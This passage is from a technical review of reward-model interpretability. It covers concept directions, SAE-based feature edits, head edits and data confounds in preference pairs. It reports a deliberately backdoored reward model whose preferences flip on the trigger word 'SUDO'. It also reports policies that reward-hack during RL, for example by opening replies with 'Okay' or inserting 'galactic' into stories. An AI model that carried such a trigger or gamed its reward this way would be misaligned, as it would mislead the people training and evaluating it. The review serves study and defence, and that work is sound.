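Confidence and hedging are near opposites, yet both have positive cosines with Skywork's head (0.26 and 0.25). If the pairs had isolated these attributes, we would expect the cosines to have opposite signs. Most likely, the positive examples have something else in common, such as being longer or more carefully written. The paper doesn't give the number of pairs per concept, so chance may also contribute.

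Eldagla and colleagues compared the same head with eleven concepts, using 550 pairs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote. The cosines were highest for helpfulness (0.49), factuality (0.46), values (0.44), safety (0.42), diversity (0.41) and formatting (0.36). The cosine for confidence was 0.25, close to Nadaf's figure, and the cosine for fluency was near zero. Creativity, repetition and sycophancy had cosines between −0.38 and −0.40.

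The eleven directions overlap, so these are not separate findings. The squared cosines between a vector and perpendicular directions can't add up to more than 1, but here they add up to 1.66. Eldagla and colleagues measured the overlap with the effective rank, which is 11 for eleven perpendicular directions of equal length and 1 if they all coincide. Their library's effective rank was 3.5. The directions for safety and values had a cosine of 0.98, so the head could hardly treat them differently.

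Sycophancy has a cosine of −0.40, whereas Nadaf reports 0.34 for agreement. Nadaf suggests that the model rewards substantive agreement but penalises flattery, because in a separate test it gave lower scores to responses that flatteringly agreed with a false claim. That test had only two pairs, but the negative cosine in the larger library supports its result. In a similar two-pair test, Skywork's model penalised confidence, although both sets of concept pairs give confidence a positive cosine. Readers therefore need to see the pairs, because a name such as "agreement" or "confidence" is not enough to predict the sign.

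### The same concept from two text generators

Language models usually write the pairs, and patterns in their writing can end up in the concept direction. Eldagla and colleagues used two different models to generate pairs for the same six concepts from identical prompts. To find out how much of the disagreement between the directions from the two sets was noise, they also split each set in half and compared the directions from the two halves.

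| Concept | Cosine between generators | Cosine between halves, for each generator |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | −0.25 | 0.85, 0.95 |
| Confidence | 0.76 | 0.97, 0.95 |
| Fluency | 0.78 | 0.97, 0.94 |
| Diversity | 0.83 | 0.96, 0.99 |
| Formatting | 0.93 | 0.99, 0.98 |
| Creativity | 0.95 | 0.96, 0.98 |
| Average | 0.67 | about 0.95 |

Each generator gives a highly repeatable direction, but the two directions often differ. For repetition they are somewhat opposed, although both sets of texts looked correct on inspection. Perhaps one model repeated whole sentences and made the response longer, while the other kept the length constant. Repetition also lowers the average a good deal, and the other five attributes average 0.85.

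Two versions of a direction with a cosine of 0.76 between them can lead to quite different conclusions. If the head has a cosine of 0.25 with the first version, its cosine with the second can be anywhere from −0.44 to 0.82. The actual change is usually much smaller. When Eldagla and colleagues compared the population direction, fitted to people's choices, with the second generator's concepts, the concepts stayed in the same order, but diversity was no longer distinguishable from a random direction.

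They recommend naming the generator or averaging over several. Reporting the average score gap separately for each generator's pairs would also help, because a claim about scoring depends on whether that gap is similar across generators.

Another remedy is to rewrite responses in both directions. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) does this for attributes such as confidence and formatting. Suppose rewriting leaves a trace s in the hidden state h whatever the request, for example because the rewriting model uses certain words more often. Making a response more confident then changes h by v + s, where v is the effect of the added confidence, and making it less confident changes h by −v + s. Half the difference between the two changes is v, and half their sum is s. For verbosity, *BIASREDUCER* instead subtracts the effect of a matched control rewrite. Both methods assume the trace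 is the same in the two rewrites.

### Removing formatting features

Editing the model tests whether a direction or feature affects its rankings. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for features that respond to Markdown, the notation for headings, lists and bold text. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 answers in Markdown, then made plain versions by removing only the markup.

They encoded both versions with public SAEs trained on the first ten layers of the Llama model that the reward models were built from. For each feature, they averaged its strength over the tokens and subtracted the plain version's average from the Markdown version's. They then divided the mean difference by a measure of how much the differences varied, which favours features that respond consistently over those that respond strongly but rarely. Most of the 100 highest-ranked features were in the second, third and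 fourth layers. One is active on the double asterisks that mark bold text.

The edit sets the ten highest-ranked features to zero while the model reads a response. It needs no training. Sun and colleagues tested it on RM-Bench, where the correct answer is better formatted than the wrong one in the Easy split, equally well formatted in Normal, and worse formatted in Hard. The table gives the average percentage accuracy of six reward models.

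| Edit | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1 | 74.2 | 46.2 |
| Ten SAE features set to zero | 83.0 | 73.1 | 53.5 |
| Mean difference subtracted | 41.7 | 52.1 | 60.8 |

Accuracy rose by 7.3 points on Hard and fell by 5.1 on Easy, as one would expect if the features gave well-formatted answers an advantage. It fell by about one point on Normal, and the average over all three splits barely changed. Sun and colleagues also added polite phrases to rejected responses, which lowered the accuracy of Skywork's model from 65.5 to 61.0 per cent. Suppressing features found with politeness pairs raised it to 66.0.

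However, the edit only reduced the difference between Easy and Hard from 41.9 to 29.5 points, so about 70 per cent of the formatting bias remained. Skywork's model, for instance, scored 88.9 per cent on Easy and 47.3 on Hard without the edit, and 83.9 and 56.5 with it. The remaining bias could depend on other features, on later layers or on differences in style besides Markdown. This strong preference for formatting agrees with the cosine of 0.36 that Eldagla and colleagues found, and it makes Nadaf's opposite result seem like a chance effect of testing only two formatting pairs.

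Part of the effect may come from the SAE itself. The method replaces hidden states with the SAE's reconstructions, and this alone changed scores by 0.65 to 1.14, depending on the layer. Comparing the edited model with one that uses the reconstructions but keeps all the features would isolate the effect of the ten features.

Sun and colleagues also tried subtracting the mean difference between Markdown and plain text from the hidden states, without using an SAE. Accuracy fell sharply, and they conclude that the features must be separated with an SAE before the bias can be removed. But the comparison is weak, because the method subtracts the same vector from every response, whether or not it contains Markdown. At the final layer, this would not change any ranking, because the vector cancels in Δ.

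At earlier layers, the edit affects rankings only through how later layers respond to an unusual input. The residual stream also carries each subtraction forward, so subtracting a similar difference at several layers removes it several times. After the edit, Skywork's model had an accuracy of 20.8 per cent on Easy and 81.5 per cent on Hard, so it now strongly preferred the plainer answer. A fairer comparison would remove only the part of each hidden state that lies along the formatting direction. That would change a plain response little and a formatted one more.

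Editing the ten features found in Skywork's model also affected other reward models built on the same Llama model. In URM, the edit changed the Easy, Normal and Hard scores from 83.9, 73.7 and 53.7 per cent to 72.7, 72.6 and 67.9, so formatting then had little effect on the rankings. In Tulu, the same edit lowered the Normal score from 73.8 to 63.4, so the features had also helped that model rank answers with the same formatting.

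### Restoring preferences that a small change reversed

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) starts from pairs that a model ranks correctly and alters the wording until the ranking flips. The study used three kinds of alteration:

- **Paraphrases.** GPT-4o rewrites the words to which the score is most sensitive, and repeats this until the preference reverses.
- **Added phrases.** The better response gets a warning that it may be harmful, and the worse one gets a sentence calling it helpful and safe.
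- **A trigger word.** The word "SUDO" appears in the prompt of a model that someone deliberately trained to reverse its preferences when it sees this word.

By construction, the unedited model ranks all of the original pairs correctly and none of the altered ones. The study compared two repairs, both based on SAE features at layer 12. Feature steering finds the features that are more active on altered text and suppresses them. Residual correction leaves the model unchanged and adds a second score, which is a weighted sum of the SAE features. This score is trained to correct the ranking of altered pairs and to stay near zero on original ones.

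The table shows some results on pairs from a harmlessness dataset. The last column gives accuracy on RewardBench 2 before and after the repair. All figures are percentages.

| Model and alteration | Repair | Altered pairs now right | Original pairs still right | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B, paraphrases | Steering | 29.5 | 85.8 | 87.0 → 81.4 |
| | Correction | 20.5 | 93.8 | 87.0 → 87.1 |
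| Skywork V2, Llama 8B, added phrases | Steering | 25.2 | 83.9 | 87.0 → 81.3 |
| | Correction | 81.3 | 96.1 | 87.0 → 86.4 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 4B, paraphrases | Steering | 44.0 | 76.8 | 83.0 → 59.6 |
| | Correction | 33.3 | 93.5 | 83.0 → 83.0 |
| Poisoned 7B, trigger word | Steering | 95.1 | 95.6 | 41.8 → 41.3 |
| | Correction | 21.3 | 97.7 | 41.8 → 41.5 |

The trigger word gives the clearest causal result. Suppressing a small set of features restored 95 per cent of the preferences that the trigger had reversed and left nearly everything else unchanged. The trigger's effect on the ranking therefore passes through, or at least depends on, those features.

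The evidence for paraphrases is much weaker. The rewriting stops as soon as the preference reverses, so the model probably prefers the wrong response by only a small margin in many pairs, and almost any change to the scores would correct some of them. On the Qwen model, steering restored the correct preference in 44 per cent of the altered pairs, but it also reversed the correct preference in 23 per cent of the original ones and lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 23 points. Suppressing the same number of randomly chosen features would show how much of the recovery is specific to the selected ones.

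Residual correction has better overall accuracy but reveals less about the original scoring function, because it can learn to recognise an added phrase and compensate for it regardless of why the phrase changed the score. A successful correction shows that the features contain enough information to detect the problem, but not that the model used those features.

The study also trained classifiers to tell altered pairs from original ones. For paraphrases on the Skywork Llama model, a classifier using SAE features was 94.6 per cent accurate, while one using hidden states was only 50.9 per cent accurate. The study attributes this to the SAE separating stable features from unstable ones. The gap could also arise because the SAE processes each token before the averaging, so a feature active on only a few tokens can survive, whereas averaging hidden states may blur it. The classifier may also have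 learned to recognise GPT-4o's writing, since GPT-4o wrote all the paraphrases. A comparison with paraphrases that failed to reverse the preference would test for this.

### Changing the reward head itself

An edit to the final layer is easier to analyse, because its effect on every score follows from the algebra. If v is a concept direction of length 1, the edited head

w′ = w − (w·v)v

is at right angles to v. Movement along v no longer changes the score, and the average score gap on the pairs that defined v becomes zero.

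Such an edit is less selective when concepts overlap. In the library of Eldagla and colleagues, Skywork's head has a cosine of 0.44 with the values direction and 0.42 with the safety direction, and the two directions have a cosine of 0.98 with each other. Removing the values direction leaves 0.42 − 0.44 × 0.98, or about −0.01, along safety, so the edit would remove nearly all of the safety component too.

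Liu, Miao and colleagues edit the head for seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. They first train an SAE-style network, whose feature strengths can be negative, on difference vectors from about 54,000 ordinary preference pairs. The earlier SAE studies had not tried this kind of training on a reward model's own differences. Extra training terms tie one feature to each attribute. The length feature, for example, is trained to track the difference in word count and to rise when a rewrite lengthens a response.

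The edit doesn't use the feature's dictionary direction. Instead it uses the covariance C between the hidden states of single responses and the feature's strength z on them:

w′ = w − λ (w·C / C·C) C.

The number w·C is the covariance between the score and z, so with λ = 1 the edited score no longer covaries with the feature over the training responses. Liu, Miao and colleagues choose λ separately for each attribute. They look for the largest change in scores that keeps the loss of accuracy on held-out ordinary pairs within a limit set in advance.

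Using C as the concept direction brings back the mixing that controlled pairs are meant to avoid. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, quality and length, each with variance 1, and their covariance is 0.5 because better answers tend to be longer. The head w = (1, 0) rewards only quality. The covariance with length is C = (0.5, 1), so w·C is 0.5, and the edit with λ = 1 gives w′ = (0.8, −0.4), which penalises length. Pairs differing only in length would instead give the concept direction (0, 1), which is at right angles to w, so the edit would leave w unchanged.

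Averaged over five reward models, editing one attribute along C raised accuracy on three bias benchmarks by 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points, while editing along the dictionary directions raised it by at most 0.6 points. Combining edits for several attributes gave the following averages, in per cent.

| Benchmark | Original head | Edited head |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, Hard split | 52.5 | 60.8 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8 | 50.8 |
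| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0 | 73.9 |

These benchmarks can't distinguish a head that ignores style from one that penalises it. Arena-StyleConflict, for example, consists of 1,000 pairs in which people preferred the shorter response, and the longer one had at least as much formatting. A rule that always picks the shorter response would score 100 per cent. RM-Bench's Easy split would help tell the two apart, since a head that penalises good formatting should do badly there. The larger gains from C may partly come from penalising style rather than ignoring it.

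A training experiment gives better evidence that the edit is useful. Liu, Miao and colleagues trained two small language models against a seven-billion-parameter Mistral reward model, once with its original head and once with the edited one. Claude Sonnet 5 then rated the responses.

| Language model | Reward head used in training | Quality (1–10) | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
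| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

Qwen's responses grew by 57 words with the original head and hardly improved in quality, while with the edited head they grew by only 11 words and quality rose by 0.29. For Llama, the edit made responses shorter and less sycophantic at the same quality. Nadaf had listed as an open question whether such edits carry over to a language model trained against the edited reward. They did here, though with only one reward model and one judge.

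The experiment shows that changing w along these directions changes what training produces, but not that the original head rewarded length itself. Training against the invented head (0.8, −0.4) would also produce shorter responses than training against (1, 0), even though (1, 0) gives length no weight.

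## What the choice of pairs hides

A researcher who writes controlled pairs decides how the two responses differ. In an ordinary preference dataset, whoever sampled the responses has already made that choice, usually without an audit in mind. The equation gap = w·Δ holds for every pair, but the pairs limit what anyone can learn from it. Traits that both responses share largely cancel, nobody can separate the effects of attributes that always occur together, and some kinds of response never appear.

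### Traits that both responses share

A penalty that applies to both responses disappears in the subtraction, as with the suspected bias in ArmoRM's ratings. The prompt alone can cause this by leading both responses to mention the same topic. If a reward model subtracts five points for any mention of a particular religion, the penalty could go unnoticed in thousands of pairs about that religion. It would show up only in a pair where one response mentions the religion and the other doesn't.

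The cancellation is complete only if the shared trait adds the same amount to both scores. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that this is rarely true of traits that come from the prompt. In their example, summaries should be more concise than creative writing. Suppose z measures conciseness, and the score is −(z − 4)² for a summary and −(z − 2)² for a story. A response with z = 4 then beats one with z = 2 by 4 points if the prompt asks for a summary, and loses by 4 if it asks for a story. Over equal numbers of both prompts, the average effect of conciseness is zero, although conciseness decides every pair. Sorting the pairs by type of prompt before averaging would reveal the effect.

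### Attributes that always occur together

Suppose the chosen answer in every pair is both longer and more correct, always by the same amounts. Let v_L be the change in the hidden state from the extra length, and v_C the change from the extra correctness. If the two changes add, every difference vector is v_L + v_C, and no pair shows either change alone.

With Δ = (1, 1) and w = (3, 0), the score gap is 3. The table lists three ways to split this Δ between the two attributes.

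| v_L | v_C | Points for length | Points for correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 3 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 | 3 |
| (2, 0) | (−1, 1) | 6 | −3 |

The model might reward only length or only correctness. It might even penalise correctness but give length a bonus large enough to outweigh the penalty. Knowing w exactly doesn't show which of these is true, because we would also need to know the direction of each attribute. More pairs of the same kind wouldn't help either. An SAE trained on these differences would probably learn one feature for both attributes, and its name would depend on which attribute the labelling model identified first.

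Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call the missing condition latent positivity, which requires every combination of attributes to have some chance of appearing in the data. They are writing about learning a reward from labels, but the condition also applies to explaining an existing reward head. If the attributes are strongly but not perfectly correlated, more data does help. In a linear regression on two attributes with correlation ρ, the correlation multiplies the variance of each estimated effect by 1/(1 − ρ²), so reaching the same precision takes about 5 times as many pairs at a correlation of 0.9 and about 50 times as many at 0.99.

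The people who provide the labels can also create a correlation. In another of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's examples, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and prefer them that way. If people label responses to their own prompts, the pairs that differ in jargon come mostly from experts, and averaging the labels would make it seem that everyone likes jargon.

Pairs that differ in one attribute supply some of the missing combinations, and so can ties, which are pairs of equally good responses. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) trains on ties chosen for their effect on the model's reliance on irrelevant attributes. If the responses in a tie differ in length, training on them pushes the effect of length towards zero.

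### Good reasoning or a finished solution

Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, which studies the layer 22 activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model rather than a reward model. They took 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward pieces of step-by-step reasoning from a public collection of reinforcement learning outputs. They trained an SAE with 16,384 features on the activations and kept the features that best separated the two groups.

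The groups formed clear clusters on those features, with a silhouette score of 0.79, compared with 0.005 on all the features. This score is near 0 for overlapping groups and 1 for perfectly separate ones. But the groups also differed in simpler ways. A final answer in a box appeared in 99 per cent of the high-reward texts and 69 per cent of the low-reward ones. All of the high-reward texts closed their reasoning section, compared with 83 per cent of the low-reward ones. The median lengths were 1,211 and 453 words. A classifier that used only these three cues had an AUC of 0.70, so the SAE features may mostly detect whether the model finished its solution, rather than whether it reasoned well.

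Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the separation largely reflects completeness, but their results support only a weaker claim. The AUC is 0.70 ± 0.20. A classifier based on word counts reached 0.84, and still reached 0.83 after they removed digits and the words that mark an answer. The groups therefore differ in other vocabulary too, perhaps because they contain different problems. The 0.79 is also inflated, because they measured the separation on the same texts they had used to select the features. A public SAE trained on ordinary text did not separate the groups at all. Comparing only finished solutions to the same problems would show whether any feature tracks the quality of the reasoning.

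Preference pairs would have the same confound if the rejected solutions tended to break off early. Each Δ would then combine the difference between right and wrong with the difference between finished and unfinished.

### Responses that no pair contains

Reinforcement learning can find kinds of response that are missing from every dataset. Suppose one response in 100,000 has a trait that the reward model overvalues. RewardBench's 2,985 pairs contain 5,970 responses, so the chance that any of them has the trait is about 6 per cent. A training run that samples 512 responses at each of 200 steps produces 102,400 responses, so the trait will probably turn up. If a response with the trait gets a high score, training makes the trait more common.

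Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, used runs of this size to train a language model as a clinical counsellor, with rewards from a Bradley–Terry model fitted to psychologists' preferences. The reward kept rising, but the counsellor's rating on an external benchmark peaked at 3.69 on a scale from 1 to 6, then fell to 3.37. The share of replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 per cent. In a second experiment, on creative writing, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic".

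The remedy is a list of penalties that changes during training. Every five steps, another language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores and looks for a bad habit that the reward model seems to encourage, such as asking several questions at once. A judge model then checks every response for the habits on the list, and each habit it finds lowers the response's score by 0.5 points. With the penalties, the final rating was 3.80.

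Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model itself. They built about 15,000 new pairs in which the preferred response had none of the 20 habits found in the first run and the rejected response had at least one. They retrained the model on these and the original 30,000 or so pairs. Its accuracy on test pairs barely rose, from 78.48 to 78.61 per cent. When they trained a counsellor against the new model, the benchmark rating again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. This time the penalty writer listed 15 habits, which Baldo and colleagues describe as mostly different from the first 20.

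If this is right, an audit of existing pairs can confirm a fault but can't rule out others. Difference vectors from a dataset can reveal a habit only if the two responses in some of the pairs differ in that habit. A model corrected for every fault found this way may still have faults that appear only after a new training run. Test accuracy did not reveal the faults in either case.

But the claim that the habits were mostly different is weaker than it sounds, because Baldo and colleagues didn't count the overlap, and at least six of the 15 new descriptions closely match old ones. Both lists have an entry titled "Stacked multi-part questions," and both include restating the person's words before asking a question. In these cases, the retraining may have failed to remove a known bias. Other habits look new, such as closing a conversation with a bare "Night." Many of the original habits made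 replies longer, so the short sign-off could be an overcorrection.

Because a language model writes the penalties from small random samples, a repeat run against the original reward model would show how much the lists vary by chance. The new pairs may also have passed on old biases, because Baldo and colleagues required each preferred response to score highly under the original reward model. The counselling data and reward model are private, so others will find the result hard to check.

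### Scoring every token as a response

Scoring responses that nobody selected is one way to avoid the limits of a dataset. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer, about 128,000 tokens for a Llama 3 model and 256,000 for a Gemma model. The ten included Skywork's v0.2 model and ArmoRM.

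The results include faults that ordinary pairs would probably not show. In a three-billion-parameter Llama model, "homosexuals" had the second-lowest score of the tokens that Christian and colleagues list, among fragments of computer code. A low score for "greatest thing ever" could mean only that the word is an odd answer. But when they searched a two-billion-parameter Gemma model for the lowest-scoring short answers, "Jews" appeared in the results for both the greatest and the worst thing ever, which suggests that the model penalises the word itself. If both responses in a preference pair mention the group, much of such a penalty would cancel.

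Christian and colleagues suspect that such words are over-represented in the rejected responses of safety data, but they did not test this. They also found that more common words tended to score higher, even after accounting for whether a word is positive or negative. This effect was significant in only two to eight of the ten models, depending on the prompt. They suggest that reward models inherit this bias from the language models they start from.

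For comparison with people, the reward models scored about 7,500 items from a website where visitors choose between pairs of things. "Black people" ranked around 203rd with the visitors and 6,591st on average with the models. The average rank correlation between a model and the visitors was 0.29, so they put about 65 per cent of item pairs in the same order. Two reward models agreed on about 78 per cent. Differences in taste explain some of the disagreement, and the visitors aren't a representative sample, but models with similar benchmark results clearly differ a good deal outside those benchmarks.

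One-word answers are also far from what a reward model normally scores, so a low score for a group's name doesn't show how the model would score a paragraph about that group. There are too many long answers to try them all, so Christian and colleagues used gradients to search for high-scoring ones. On the original question, the Gemma model's highest-scoring single token was "LOVE", which scored 4.6. With three tokens, the search found `**LIFE.`, which scored 9.4 (the two asterisks mark bold text).

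The method uses only scores, but it would combine well with difference vectors. Any two tokens form a pair that shares the same prompt, and storing one hidden state per token for a Llama model takes about two gigabytes. Researchers could then use the reward head to find which directions separate the penalised words from the rest.

### Responses far from every named dimension

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, offer a way to detect responses that lie outside the known data. They collected labelled responses for six dimensions: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each dimension, they grouped the reward model's hidden states into clusters and stored each cluster's centre. They then measured the distance from a new response's hidden state to every centre.

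Some responses were far from all the centres. Huo and colleagues infer that the model's scores for these responses may not depend on any of the six dimensions, and write that the mechanism "remains uncertain". But distance is a poor guide to what determines a score, because even a large change in a hidden state leaves the score the same if it is at right angles to w. A question about pipe bombs was close to the harmlessness centres, perhaps just because the harmlessness data consists of similar questions. Distance is a better measure of how much a response resembles the labelled data.

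Filtering responses by this distance seems to help. During reinforcement learning, Huo and colleagues discarded every response more than 140 units from its nearest centre. The resulting model won 62.5 per cent of comparisons with the model before this training. Ordinary training gave a win rate of 57.3 per cent, and discarding the same number of responses at random gave 54.3 per cent. These figures come from a single training seed, but they fit the idea that the reward model's scores are less reliable on unfamiliar responses.

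Checking whether responses are unusual requires their hidden states, not just the differences between them. Two responses can both lie far from the data but close to each other. Their difference vector may then look ordinary, because subtraction removes the offset they share.

### Pairs sampled during training

An obvious way to address the coverage problem is to take the pairs from the policy, the language model being trained, because the reward model has to score its responses. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that if a reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, one fitted to early responses generally stops being the best fit as the policy changes, even with unlimited data. According to *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), collecting preference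 data closer to the policy's responses can reduce this mismatch.

But sampling both responses from the same stage of training makes shared traits a problem again. If a share p of responses has some trait, 2p(1 − p) of random pairs differ in it. About 60 per cent of replies opened with "Okay" by the end, so about 48 per cent of pairs would differ in that trait. At 99 per cent, only 2 per cent of pairs would differ, so a habit like "galactic" would almost disappear from the difference vectors once nearly every response had it.

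Pairing a late response with one from before training avoids this, but the two then differ in everything that training changed. During training, the counsellor's replies became longer, started to open with "Okay" and began offering the patient two options, so the average Δ would combine all three changes.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues come closest to this kind of analysis in *IR³* (2026). For each prompt, they take one response from the trained policy and several from the model before training, and train a new reward model to pick out the trained policy's response. They then train an SAE on the hidden state that the new model's head receives, with an extra penalty on reconstruction errors that change the score. To explain a known fault, they look for features that add unusually much to the score on examples of that fault. In their tests, the new model's scores correlated with the true rewards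 at 0.89 or higher. But the new model is a reconstruction of the reward model that trained the policy, so its features may differ from the original's. The method also needs examples of the fault, so it is better for explaining known faults than for finding new ones.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) also compares responses from before and after reinforcement learning. Its reward model passes the hidden state through a bottleneck trained to keep only information about preferences. Across four language models and 15 datasets, the responses that GPT-4 identified as exploiting the reward model were far from the pre-reinforcement-learning responses in the bottleneck's output space. These distances can help developers decide when to stop training, but they don't show which trait the policy is exploiting.

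No one appears to have used the reward model that trained a policy to compute difference vectors between that policy's early and late responses. The extraction would be the same as for any other pairs, and it would need no human labels because w·Δ gives the change in score directly.

Checking a reward on the policy's own responses doesn't always reveal a fault. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) checked a language-model judge this way, using an answer key for 25,600 responses. Over 100 training steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy, with no sign that the policy was exploiting the reward. This check isn't possible for counselling and creative writing, which have no answer key.
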